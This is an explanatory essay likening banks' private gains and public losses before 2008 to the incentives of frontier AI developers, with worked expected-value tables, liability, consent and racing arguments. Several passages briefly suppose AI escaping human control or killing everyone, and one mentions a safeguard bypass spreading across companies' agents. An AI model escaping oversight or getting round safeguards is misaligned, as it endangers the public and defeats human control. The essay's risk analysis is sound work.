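# Private gains and public losses in banking before 2008 as an analogy for AI developers

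## How banks before 2008 kept the gains and passed on the extreme losses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many large banks and other financial firms held positions that earned a steady profit almost every year but could lose many times that profit in a rare bad one. Traders, executives and shareholders collected the profit. When the bad year came, much of the loss fell on lenders, taxpayers, and workers and homeowners who had never dealt with the firms. The usual name for this pattern is private gains and public losses.

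Some writers now see the same pattern at frontier AI developers, the companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among them) that build the most capable AI systems. Others think the comparison exaggerates the problem, and still others think it understates the problem. Their views depend largely on which kind of loss they have in mind. An investment loss is a fall in the value of AI companies and of the debt behind them. A compensable catastrophe is mass harm after which there are still survivors, courts and parties able to pay compensation. Unrecoverable harm is human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI, after which nobody can repair or correct anything.

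### Why a bank's owners do not bear all of its losses

A bank buys loans and securities with its owners' money, called equity or capital, and with debt, which includes deposits, bonds and overnight loans from other firms. Leverage is the use of debt to fund assets, and it is usually measured as total assets divided by equity. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $3 billion of equity has a leverage ratio of about 33 to 1. It owes its lenders the same amount whatever happens to the assets, so the owners take all of the gain and the first part of any loss. They earn 33% on their money if the assets rise by 1%, and have nothing left if the assets fall by 3%.

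Some real firms had about this much leverage. In *Financial Markets Regulation* (2009), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calculated that the combined ratio of five big investment banks rose from 22.5 to 1 in 2002 to 30.5 to 1 in 2007. The ratio for five large commercial banking groups stayed near 13.4 to 1 over the same years, though GAO warns that the ratio leaves out risks that firms kept off their balance sheets. By another measure, which Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* quotes from the official inquiry into the crisis, leverage at the five investment banks went as high as 40 to 1.

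Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. If the bank above loses $30 billion, its owners lose $3 billion and its lenders stand to lose the other $27 billion. That risk ought to make lenders careful. They could charge a reckless bank more interest or take their money elsewhere.

A bank's lenders, including its depositors, have less reason to check its risks if they expect the state to cover their losses. Some of this protection is set out in law, such as insurance on ordinary deposits. The rest is an implicit guarantee, a widespread expectation, not written in any law, that the state will rescue a company. Either kind can produce moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. This can happen even if no banker is planning on a bailout, as long as lenders keep lending cheaply to a bank whose risks should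 have worried them.

### One position, followed from the trader to the state

Suppose a bank with $100 billion of assets and $3 billion of equity takes a position that has a 96% chance each year of gaining $1 billion and a 4% chance of losing $30 billion. The $30 billion is a tail loss, meaning one that is very large but very unlikely in any one year. The bank pays 10% of gains to its traders and the rest to shareholders each year, so its equity stays at $3 billion.

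| Who | Good year (96%) | Bad year (4%) | Expected result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traders | +$0.1bn | 0 | +$0.096bn |
| Shareholders | +$0.9bn | −$3bn | +$0.744bn |
| Creditors or the state | 0 | −$27bn | −$1.08bn |
| Everyone together | +$1bn | −$30bn | −$0.24bn |

The traders cannot lose. In a bad year they get no bonus and may need new jobs, but they keep the bonuses of earlier years. Their skin in the game, meaning a decision-maker's own exposure to the losses the decision may cause, is zero in this arithmetic. (Real traders often held shares in their own bank, which complicates matters.)

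Shareholders should still like the position, even though their equity is at stake. They earn 30% on that equity in a good year and lose all of it in a bad one, so their expected return is about 25% a year. If they were liable for the whole $30 billion, they would expect to lose $336 million a year and would tell the traders to stop.

Creditors who saw the risk and expected to bear the $27 billion loss themselves would need $1.125 billion of extra interest in each good year to break even. That is more than the position earns, so the trade would no longer be profitable for the bank. The trade can continue if creditors don't see the risk, or if they see it and expect a rescue. If they are rescued, the state bears the loss shown for them in the table, usually without having charged anything for taking on the risk.

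A safe alternative that earned a certain $0.5 billion a year would give traders $0.05 billion and shareholders $0.45 billion, and nobody would lose anything. Both groups do better from the risky position, even though it destroys $0.24 billion a year on average. Better alignment between traders and shareholders would not help here, because both already prefer the risky position.

This risk is hard to detect from a bank's track record. A bank running this position has a 96% chance of avoiding a loss each year, so about two in three such banks would go ten years without one (0.96^10 ≈ 66%), reporting a 30% return on equity every year. The traders would collect $1 billion over that decade. A regulator who began with even odds that a bank was either truly safe or running this position should, after ten years without a loss, be only 60% confident that it was safe.

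### Merton's put option

The bottom half of that table describes a put option, a contract that gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price, however little it is worth by then. The economist Robert Merton showed in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (1977) that a guarantee on a bank's debt is such an option. In effect, the owners may hand the bank's assets to the guarantor, who must then pay off the debt in full.

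If a guaranteed bank's assets are worth A when its debt D falls due, the owners hold max(A − D, 0), which is whatever is left after paying the lenders, and the guarantor owes max(D − A, 0), which is whatever is missing. In the example, D is $97 billion. In a good year A is $101 billion, so the owners hold $4 billion before bonuses and the guarantor owes nothing. In a bad year A is $70 billion, so the owners hold nothing and the guarantor owes $27 billion. For any A, the owners' amount minus the guarantor's amount equals A − D, the bank's true net worth. The owners therefore have that net worth, which can be negative, plus a put option that covers any shortfall.

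An option has a price even in years when nobody uses it. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* explains that Merton derived the cost of deposit insurance from the option-pricing formula Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. The formula's inputs include the value of the underlying asset and its volatility, or how widely that value swings. Higher volatility can benefit the owners at the guarantor's expense, even if the average value of the assets stays the same. If a bank with the same $97 billion of debt has assets that will be worth either $102 billion or $98 billion, with equal chances, the owners hold $3 billion on average and the guarantor never pays. If the assets will instead be worth either $120 billion or $80 billion, the owners hold $11.5 billion on average and the guarantor pays $8.5 billion on average. The owners' extra $8.5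 billion comes entirely from the guarantor, because the average value of the assets is still $100 billion.

A guarantor could charge a premium that rose with the risk, as a fire insurer does, but nobody can charge a bank for a guarantee that does not officially exist. The owners of a firm with an implicit guarantee could therefore increase the guarantee's value at no cost by taking more risk or borrowing more.

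### Rajan's warning

Merton's result explains why shareholders might want tail losses, but it does little to explain why the people they hire would seek them. Raghuram Rajan, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, took up that question in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (2005). He gave the paper as a speech that August at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, where central bankers had gathered to discuss the legacy of Alan Greenspan, the long-serving chairman of the Federal Reserve.

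Rajan argued that bank managers in the 1950s and 1960s drew largely fixed salaries and faced little competition. Because a bad decision could start a run by depositors and a brilliant one earned the manager little, they were very cautious, and the system was inefficient. Deregulation and new technology then moved much of people's savings to investment managers, whose pay had to depend on results. A typical hedge fund manager took 1% of the assets each year plus 20% of returns above some minimum. Clients also poured money into funds that had just beaten the market and were much slower to leave those that had lagged it, so a manager gained more from a good year than he lost from a bad one.

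Investors knew that anyone can raise returns by taking more risk, so they compared managers with rivals following a similar strategy and looked for alpha, the extra return a manager earns for a given amount of risk. This correction works only for risk that shows up in the record. A manager who quietly sells insurance against disaster collects premiums every month, and until the disaster comes, the result looks like high return for low risk, which investors take for skill. Telling the difference would require a very long record, far longer than the period over which most managers earn their bonuses. Rajan concluded that managers "will take these risks if they can."

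His example was insurance companies and pension funds that sold guarantees against corporate defaults. He also pointed to US money market funds that had used risky derivatives to increase their returns. These funds nearly failed to hold their value in 1994, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates quickly, and some of their parent companies had to bail them out.

Rajan described herding alongside hidden tail risk. A manager who loses money when all his competitors do can blame the market and find another job, whereas one who stays out of a boom loses clients while it lasts. So managers crowd into the same positions, which pushes prices further from what the assets are worth and makes a violent correction more likely. Herding also makes banks' bad years coincide, whereas the worked example treated them as independent.

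Rajan was cautious about how far this applied to banks. His argument was mainly about investment managers, and he thought bankers' pay was less closely tied to returns. But banks earned money by originating whatever risks investors wanted to buy, including "interest-only" mortgages, and they usually had to keep the most volatile part of what they created. If banks had losses and nobody knew where they were, he wrote, lending between banks could freeze. He thought a catastrophic meltdown was more likely than before, though the probability was "still small". As a remedy, he suggested rules that would put managers' own wealth at stake.

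In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005), then a Federal Reserve governor, responded without alarm. He began from what he called the Greenspan doctrine of relying on private interest and technological change within a stable economy. Rajan had conceded that nobody would know whether his worries were serious until something tested the system.

### Mortgages, AIG and the failures of September 2008

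Before 2008, banks bundled American home loans into securities and cut each bundle into slices. Holders of the top slice were paid first, and the lower slices were hard to sell. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter in the report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the crisis, describes how banks pooled the unpopular slices of many bundles into a new security, called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and cut that into slices too. Rating agencies gave most of the new slices their top grade, on the theory that borrowers in different regions would not default together. Everyone who built or rated CDOs earned fees based on the dollar volume sold, and according to the Commission, the bankers' bonuses rose with those fees.

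Several banks kept the "super-senior" slices, which were supposedly safer than the top grade, and held little or no capital against them. Other holders bought protection from American International Group (AIG), an insurance company with over $1 trillion in assets. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts under which the buyer pays a regular premium and the seller covers the loss if a security defaults. Few positions match the one in the table more closely. According to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), the subsidiary's operating income rose from $131 million in 1994 to $949 million in 2006. In 2007 it lost $11.5 billion, twice its combined net income for those thirteen years.

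People inside the unit had the incentive Rajan had described. In January 2010, the investor Kyle Bass testified about it, asking his listeners how much risk they would take if they were a 28-year-old mathematics star there, earning a bonus each year on the profit of a trading book that required no money up front. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission similarly found that pay across the industry often encouraged bets with a huge upside and a limited downside, "from the corporate boardroom to the mortgage broker on the street." Three commissioners dissented from the majority's conclusions, and economists still dispute how much pay had to do with the crisis. The banks' behavior also fits another explanation, since the Commission found that firms that kept the safest-looking slices had believed their own models.

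House prices fell, borrowers defaulted across the country at once, and the firms with the most leverage ran out of equity first. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve backed the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns to JPMorgan Chase with $28.2 billion of loans. The government later took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant mortgage companies. It then did not rescue Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, which filed for bankruptcy on September 15. Both Lehman's shareholders and its creditors took losses.

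AIG was next. Its customers had the right to demand cash as security when the insured CDOs lost value or AIG's own credit rating fell, and by that September it could not raise the cash. On September 16 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York rescued it with an $85 billion credit line. Total government assistance eventually reached $182 billion.

The four parties in the table fared at AIG roughly as the arithmetic would suggest:

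- Staff kept what they had earned, and some got more. Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (2026), a report from an advocacy group, counts over $165 million in retention bonuses that AIG paid within months of the rescue.
- Shareholders lost most of the company but not quite all of it. Taxpayers ended up owning 80%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Former AIG exec defends his actions* reported.
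- Creditors who had bought swaps lost nothing. Staff of the House Oversight Committee put the payments to them at $62.1 billion.
- The state carried the risk that AIG would never pay it back.

Timothy Geithner, who ran the New York Fed at the time, testified that paying the swap holders in full was necessary to stop a panic. The Congressional Oversight Panel thought the government had given up its bargaining power too easily. It also observed that markets took the rescue to mean that the government implicitly guaranteed every firm that was too big to fail. The government had let Lehman fail a day before the rescue, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission blamed this inconsistency for making the panic worse.

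### What the banks repaid

The Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) became law on October 3, 2008, with authority to spend up to $700 billion. In its final accounting, the Congressional Budget Office (2024) reported that the Treasury had paid out $444 billion, at a net cost of $31 billion. Most of the money, $313 billion, went to financial institutions, and the government made a net gain of $9 billion on it, even after losing $15 billion on AIG. Aid to the carmakers cost $12 billion. Another $31 billion went to programs to help homeowners avoid foreclosure, mostly as grants.

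On this program at least, the banks repaid the public with a profit. That doesn't really refute the charge of public losses, because the Treasury took on the risk before anyone knew how it would end. The Congressional Budget Office notes that the realized cost was near the low end of what officials had anticipated at the start. In June 2010 it still estimated a $36 billion loss on AIG. Taking on that risk was valuable to the banks even though they repaid the money, just as free insurance is valuable to a homeowner whose house never burns.

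The Open Markets Institute objects that favorable accounts of TARP also omit the $787 billion stimulus package that Congress passed in 2009. The omission is correct in accounting for TARP, since the stimulus was not a loan to banks, but it leaves out much of what the crisis cost the public.

The larger costs never appeared in any rescue program's accounts. Leverage helps explain these costs. If the bank with $3 billion of equity loses $1 billion, the remaining $2 billion supports about $67 billion of assets at 33 to 1, so the bank must find new equity or shed about $32 billion of loans and securities. The studies GAO reviewed describe the same mechanism, in which banks cut lending by a multiple of their losses, households and businesses then spend less, and incomes fall. Some of those studies add that forced sales can push asset prices down further and set off another round, although GAO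 found that regulators and market participants disagreed about how much of this had happened.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that by early 2011 about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure and another four and a half million were in the process or seriously behind on their payments. Millions of people were out of work or could not find full-time jobs. TARP's repayments went to the Treasury. A builder laid off in 2009 had no contract with Lehman or AIG and no claim on either, and no repayment could recover the houses he would have built that year.

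## The view that AI developers hold the same one-sided bet

People who apply the banking story to AI worry most about bystanders like that builder. They argue that a frontier AI developer can profit enormously from a risky release, and that if it goes badly wrong, most of the harm will fall on people who had no share in the profit.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and one anonymous panelist made a strong version of the argument. The panelist argued that AI powerful enough to automate the whole economy would earn its developers trillions of dollars, but might also escape human control or kill everyone, in which case nobody would hold the developers liable. Every developer therefore hurries to be first and spends too little on safety, the panelist wrote, "because of privatized profits but socialized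 harms."

The policy writer Dean Ball reached a similar conclusion without assuming extinction. As Baker (2026) quotes him in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Ball imagined a malicious user using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic, which he took to be worth $800 billion, would be insolvent long before it paid for the damage, so Ball saw "little incentive" for it to prevent such attacks if prevention costs real money today.

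### From bankers to biologists to AI labs

The complaint is older than the worry about AI. The Open Markets Institute's report on the AI bubble begins with a 2010 line from the economist Joseph Stiglitz about "socializing losses as we privatize gains." Stiglitz was describing American capitalism after the bank rescues.

The author and entrepreneur Rob Reid (2019) carried the complaint over to a dangerous technology in a TED talk, *How synthetic biology could wipe out humanity*. In 2011, researchers had edited a deadly strain of bird flu to make it highly contagious. Reid expected that ability to spread from a few gifted scientists to thousands of graduate students, and eventually to anyone with a DNA printer. He then asked who should manage the danger. The subtitles on Amara, a captioning site, have him warning against making a tiny group of experts "responsible for both containing and exploiting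 synthetic biology." Society had already tried that with finance, he said, and the bankers had cut corners, privatized the gains and left everyone else with a $22 trillion bill. (That is far more than TARP cost, so he was presumably counting lost output and wealth as well.)

Reid's comparison was narrower than it sounds. He feared suicidal murderers, who would not be acting for profit, and he wanted society to train many more biologists because nearly all of them would help with defense. He used the conflicts of interest in 2008 to argue that the people who make money from a technology should not be the only ones guarding against it. This applies easily to AI, where developers run many of the safety tests on their own models. The passage now circulates in writing about AI companies, with "this technology" in place of "synthetic biology".

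Kevin Frazier, a law professor, based his analogy on a different bank. His 2024 op-ed ran in The Fulcrum as *Is AI too big to fail?* and that October in West Hawaii Today as *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario*. He describes a cautious lender that chased growth from the mid-1970s, became the country's largest commercial and industrial lender, and then suffered a run that cost regulators billions to stop. He doesn't name the bank, but it is evidently Continental Illinois, rescued in 1984. Frazier wrote that AI labs are taking gambles with "good odds of making many of us losers," and that if a lab failed financially or its models proved badly flawed, the public would probably have to save the risk takers. "Good odds" implies that the loss is likelier than a tail loss, which makes his version more alarming than the banking one and harder to defend.

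Tristan Harris, who campaigns about the social effects of technology, put more weight on competition. In an interview transcript from The Great Simplification, *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026), he described banks in 2006 racing to use high-risk instruments because any bank that abstained would lose to those that didn't. He said AI companies are in the same race and "society takes on all of that risk." His argument resembles Rajan's account of herding among investment managers. It is also in tension with one of Frazier's remedies, encouraging more competition so that no single lab would matter so much.

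Mehta (2026) gives the most technical version of the analogy in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, calling the problem facing frontier AI governance "structurally analogous" to the one facing bank regulation before 2008. He argues that finding a risk doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it, and that checking models one at a time can miss a danger building up across all the developers at once. For example, someone who finds a way around the safeguards of one company's AI agent might discover that it also works on similar agents elsewhere before any company's internal review can respond. Both gaps would exist even if every developer expected to pay in full for the harm it caused.

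### Three kinds of loss

These writers have different disasters in mind, and the comparison with banking changes depending on who would be left afterward to pay or be paid.

An investment loss can hurt the public without any physical harm, if the state steps in or if a slump in AI shares spreads to jobs and lending. This is the Open Markets Institute's concern and half of Frazier's. It also comes closest to what Harris described, a depression in which people can't afford to keep their houses.

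A compensable catastrophe leaves victims with claims against the developer. Ball's cyberattack is the clearest case, and the flawed models in Frazier's op-ed also belong here if the damage is large enough. Once the developer's money runs out, the victims bear the remaining losses, without any government deciding on a bailout. Compensation would not restore the dead, but governments could change the rules, and other developers would have seen what happened to the one responsible. Reid's talk included a disaster of roughly this kind, in which a germ that was only 0.1% effective killed about eight million people.

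The anonymous panelist meant unrecoverable harm, which is also the worst case in Reid's talk. Mehta's concerns range from misuse and cascading failures to loss of control, so they cover both this kind of harm and the previous one. Finance offers little guidance on unrecoverable harm. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) lists possible irreversibility among four features of systemic risk, but it draws these features from complexity science and nuclear safety as well as finance. The finance definitions it quotes concern failures that spread from one institution to the next.

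Extinction would kill the developers too, so they would hardly be passing the loss on to others. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) gives two reasons why people might deploy a dangerous system anyway. What they stand to gain can outweigh the risk to their own lives. And if somebody else is likely to take the same risk, holding back does less to make anyone safer.

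### A release that pays its owners and costs the public

In an example like the one about the bank, a developer worth $800 billion is considering a release that would earn it $20 billion, with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm instead. The $800 billion and the $5 trillion are Ball's figures, and the other two are invented. If the harm occurs, the owners lose the whole company, its $800 billion value goes to the victims, and the public bears the other $4.2 trillion.

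| Who | No catastrophe (99%) | Catastrophe (1%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +$20bn | −$800bn | +$11.8bn |
| Public | 0 | −$4,200bn | −$42bn |
| Everyone together | +$20bn | −$5,000bn | −$30.2bn |

The release destroys $30.2 billion on average, but the owners should still want to go ahead. They bear 16% of the loss. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion by June 2026. At that value, the owners would bear 19% of the loss.

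By the same arithmetic, extra testing that halved the risk to 0.5% would be worth $25.1 billion to everyone together but only $4.1 billion to the owners. If the testing cost $10 billion, the owners would refuse to pay for it, even though its total benefit would exceed its cost.

Even so, these owners have more to lose relative to their gain than the bank's shareholders did. The shareholders risked about three times what they earned in a good year, and would have kept their position at any chance of disaster below 23%. The developer's owners risk 40 times their gain and would cancel the release if the chance of catastrophe rose above 2.4%. They would make the wrong choice only if that chance were between about 0.4% and 2.4%, because below 0.4% the release is worthwhile for everyone together.

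The result therefore depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. Baker assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $5 trillion event. With that figure in the table, the combined expected gain is about $19.5 billion and the release looks sensible, though the public still bears a small expected loss. The survey by Saeri and colleagues can't establish the probability. Its panel gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual, but a catastrophe could mean as little as $100 billion in losses, which a developer worth $800 billion might be able to pay. A good safety record wouldn't establish it either, because a developer that made twenty releases with a 1% risk each would still have an 82% chance of avoiding any catastrophe.

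The example also leaves out benefits to users, who often get more from a product than they pay for it. If this release were worth about $42 billion more to its users than they paid, the public as a whole would break even on average, though the victims might be quite different people from the users who gained.

Baker agrees with Ball that developers have too weak an incentive to invest in safety, but thinks "little incentive" overstates this. He caps the company's loss at $400 billion because much of its value is goodwill that would vanish if it failed. That figure is a better estimate of what victims could collect than of what owners would lose, since owners would still lose the whole company. By his figures, the developer has only 8% as much at stake as society does. But in a model where each extra dollar of safety spending does less than the last, the developer would spend $13.3 million,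 while the best amount for society would be $35.2 million. An owner who faces only a small part of the harm may still pay for the cheapest and most effective precautions and skip the less cost-effective ones.

### How closely the parts match

AI developers resemble banks in the way that matters most to Ball, because limited liability caps what the owners of either can lose. Their gains look less alike. AIG's swaps brought in modest premiums year after year, whereas the developers the panelist describes hope to earn trillions of dollars but may never do so. Investors in AI are therefore less likely to mistake a hidden risk for steady, safe income, which was Rajan's main concern. They can see that their investment is risky, even if they can't see how much harm it might do to others.

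The guarantee is also a close match, but the state does not provide it when the catastrophe is compensable. A developer's owners could hand over an $800 billion company and leave its victims with a $4.2 trillion shortfall. This is equivalent to Merton's put option, and its expected cost is the $42 billion public loss in the table. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) lists this judgment-proof problem among three reasons why frontier developers underinvest in safety, along with the race between them and the slow pace of regulation. For an investment loss, by contrast, owners and lenders would need a rescue, or at least a widespread expectation of one, to have such a guarantee.

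The comparison with bank creditors works well only for investment losses, because AI companies have lenders just as banks do. In a catastrophe, the victims take the creditors' place, and most of them never agreed to lend the developer anything. Unlike a bank's creditors, who could have charged for the risk or withdrawn their money, a hospital that loses its systems in a cyberattack could not have charged the developer anything beforehand. Bank guarantees weakened the discipline that lenders might have imposed, but potential victims of AI never had a way to impose any, which makes the AI problem worse.

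The trader is the weakest match. Traders kept their past bonuses when the bank failed, while founders and staff at AI companies hold much of their wealth in shares that a catastrophe could make worthless. Their motives may differ too. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) suggests four reasons why AI leaders press on despite the dangers they describe: short-term commercial incentives, the belief that someone else will build the technology anyway, a confident "we can handle it" culture, and each company's conviction that humanity needs it to get there first. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI, whereas mortgage traders probably didn't see their work as a way to keep mortgages out of worse hands.

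Before 2008, bank supervisors had legal powers but failed to use them well enough. Mehta, writing in July 2026, describes a weaker starting point for AI regulation in the United States. He proposes that two Commerce Department bodies collect reports of AI incidents, but neither had the authority to demand them. The European Union requires testing and incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models, but Mehta notes that systems built purely for a developer's own use largely fall outside its rules.

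His other worry, about risks that build up across companies, has a good parallel in the 2008 crisis. Rating agencies had assumed that borrowers in different regions would not default together. AI developers may likewise share training data, cloud providers and software tools, so that one weakness appears in many products. But the trouble spreads differently. Banks passed losses to one another through debts and forced sales, while Hacker and colleagues describe a single widely used model whose errors reach hiring, lending and content moderation at once, even if no company fails. Mehta proposes safety buffers modeled on bank capital and accepts that the analogy fails in several places.

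### The people who were never asked

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that AI developers are risking people's lives without asking them, an objection that would hold even if the developers could pay for any harm they caused. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift and asks the family in the back seat whether to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but the driver at least asked. Häggström believes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is risking human extinction, and Altman has asked few or none of the world's eight billion people whether they accept that risk.

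Part of this objection also applies to the banks. Shareholders and lenders chose to put money into them, but the laid-off builder made no such choice, and Congress voted on the rescue only after the damage had begun. But consent is separate from who pays. Insuring a developer for the full $5 trillion would correct the incentives in the table, but the developer still would not have asked anyone's permission. The benefits to users don't answer the objection either, because a person who has never used an AI product would face the same risk as a paying customer.

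Häggström admits that consent is hard to apply on this scale. Each patient can refuse medical treatment, but if each of eight billion people could veto a large engineering project, none would go ahead. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that consent without a right to opt out should not be called informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, and in August 2025 he saw neither condition in place.

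Accepting the risk of one release would also not mean accepting the risk of the next. Häggström points out that if people accept a 2% risk of extinction from one model, developers could claim the same allowance for its successor and for every rival's model, and after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. With the 1% risk in the example above, humanity would reach that point after 69 releases, assuming the risks are independent.

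## The view that developers already share the losses

Some people conclude that the banking comparison fails for the worst AI outcomes, because developers would share the losses. A banker whose firm collapsed in 2008 could live on bonuses from earlier years, but if an AI system killed everyone, the head of the company that built it would die too, along with their family.

People often raise this objection as a question. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think superhuman AI would kill everyone. In an online supplement to the book, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, they expect readers to ask why anyone is building it, since "If everyone dies, they die too." A reader of *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation*, a 2023 post about a dispute between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, asked, "However selfish, don't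 these people want to live too?"

Some well-known figures in AI have come close to this view without quite arguing it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a press event in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," as Fortune (2023) reported. He assumed that developers would notice the danger in time and want to stop. At the TED conference in April 2025, Chris Anderson asked Sam Altman whether he would press a button that would probably give his son an unbelievable life but had a 10% chance of destroying him. According to The Singju Post's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI Safety and Power*, Altman said he would not, and that he didn't feel his work was like that. He added that he had cared about not destroying the world even before he had a child. He was describing his own motives and didn't claim that developers' incentives match the public's.

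### One life among eight billion

The best case for the objection works even if developers bear only a small share of the harm. An airline pilot risks only one of the 200 lives on board, but passengers can rely on the pilot's wish to land safely because they share it. Likewise, a developer has one life to lose and would enjoy the same medical advances and higher incomes as everyone else. If the developer's gains and losses are in the same proportion as other people's, a purely selfish developer will take only the risks that other selfish people would accept. Any recklessness would then come from misjudging the risk, and the remedy would be research into how dangerous AI is rather than a tax or stricter liability.

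Suppose a developer values their own life at $1 billion and is considering a release with a 1% risk of human extinction. The developer's expected loss is $10 million. If the world's 8 billion people value their own lives at only $1 million each, their expected loss is $10,000 per person, or $80 trillion in total. The developer bears about one eight-millionth of that total.

These figures use what economists call the value of a statistical life. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explained the method in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death has an implied value of $1 million. The developer's $1 billion therefore reflects willingness to pay, which depends heavily on wealth, and doesn't measure whose life matters more. The method works best for small risks, and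 some people would refuse a 1% chance of death for any amount of money.

Bearing only a tiny share of the loss would be harmless if the developer also received only a tiny share of the gain. Everyone could reasonably accept the release if it were worth more than $10,000 to each person, and very capable AI might be worth that much. But the developer will go ahead whenever their own gain exceeds $10 million, whether other people gain $10,000 each or $10. A founder who expects to make $100 million would accept a risk of up to 10%, while a person who expects $100 worth of cheaper software should accept no more than 1 in 10,000. Similarly, the fact that the pilot shares the passengers' risk would be much less reassuring if the airline paid the pilot $100 million for arriving early.

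Even counting the losses on their shares, a developer's owners bear only part of the total loss. The owners of the $800 billion developer in the earlier example would lose $8 billion on average from a 1% risk of extinction, or 0.01% of $80 trillion. In Ball's cyberattack, the owners bore 16% of the loss.

People not yet born would lose most from extinction, if they count, and as Leigh points out, they can't sue, vote or buy insurance. But the self-interest of people alive today can justify a great deal of caution. In *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, the economist Charles Jones ran simulations that put no value on future generations, and the best level of spending on safety still averaged more than 8% of GDP. Spending was not worthwhile in some simulations, mainly where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Jones was calculating what a whole society should spend, however.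 A developer who paid the whole bill would be protecting 8 billion people but would benefit only from the protection of their own life.

### Altruism, optimism and rivals

The developer's $10 million changes a lot with what they care about and what they believe.

| Developer's view | Cost of the risk to the developer | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, cares only about own life | $10 million | $80 trillion |
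| Also values every other person's life at $100 | $8.01 billion | $80 trillion |
| Selfish, but believes the risk is one in a million | $1,000 | $8 billion, if the belief is right |
| Selfish, and 90% sure a rival would otherwise take the same risk | $1 million | $8 trillion |

Altruism makes the largest difference. If a developer valued each stranger's life at $100, a ten-thousandth of what the stranger would, other people's deaths would matter to the developer about 800 times as much as their own death. This is the most hopeful version of the shared-fate argument, and it depends more on conscience than on fear of death.

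People's concern for others doesn't usually grow in proportion to the number of people affected. In *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an economist borrows Smith's example of someone who hears that an earthquake has killed 100,000 people abroad and then cuts off a fingertip. His students admit that it's the finger they would mention on the phone to their mothers. AI Impacts describes a person deciding whether to cancel a project that has a 1% chance of ending humanity's future. If canceling would end their career, they would do it only if they valued humanity's future more than 100 times as much as the career. This person cares a great deal about humanity's future, but less than ten times as much as about their career.

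An altruist also counts the good that AI might do for others. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction because AI might save humanity from other dangers. A developer who agreed with Aaronson would approve the release in the example out of concern for everyone, but many of the people it would put at risk might still refuse.

A developer who thinks the risk is tiny has much less reason to hesitate. At one in a million, the release costs the developer $1,000, although Häggström calculates that it would still kill 8,000 people on average. He is wary, however, of basing a decision on a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. There may be little wrong with the decision if the developer has judged the risk correctly. But if the risk is actually much higher, fear of death won't hold the developer back, because people respond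 to the danger they believe they are in. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed by one of his own engines in 1930. His apprentice went on to develop better precautions, but nobody could do that after an extinction.

The Manhattan Project is a closer parallel. Its physicists were not entirely certain that the first nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and concluded that ignition was very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable." The physicists had a reason to check because their own lives were at stake, but they went ahead with the test in July 1945 without waiting for certainty.

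Optimism can't be the whole explanation, since some AI leaders give high estimates of the risk. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. Yudkowsky and Soares note that engineers generally design bridges to have less than a 1-in-100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. They suspect that executives who give estimates like Amodei's have grown used to the numbers and don't feel them as a threat to their own families. They acknowledge that this is guesswork, but it could be true even if none of the executives are indifferent to death.

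LeCun's assurance has a related weakness. A commenter on the post about his dispute with Yudkowsky thought the real disagreement was about how much warning there would be and how reliably companies like Meta would stop. It is harder to count on every company stopping when there are several of them. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so, even if all five want very much to survive.

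A developer may also believe that a rival will take the same risk anyway. Elon Musk, who had warned that AI was more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had held back until he realized "it's happening whether I do it or not." He preferred taking part to watching. In the table, a developer who is 90% sure that a rival would otherwise take the same risk can expect to remove only a tenth of it by holding back. The developer's personal cost of going ahead therefore drops to $1 million, while the gain from being first may be just as large.

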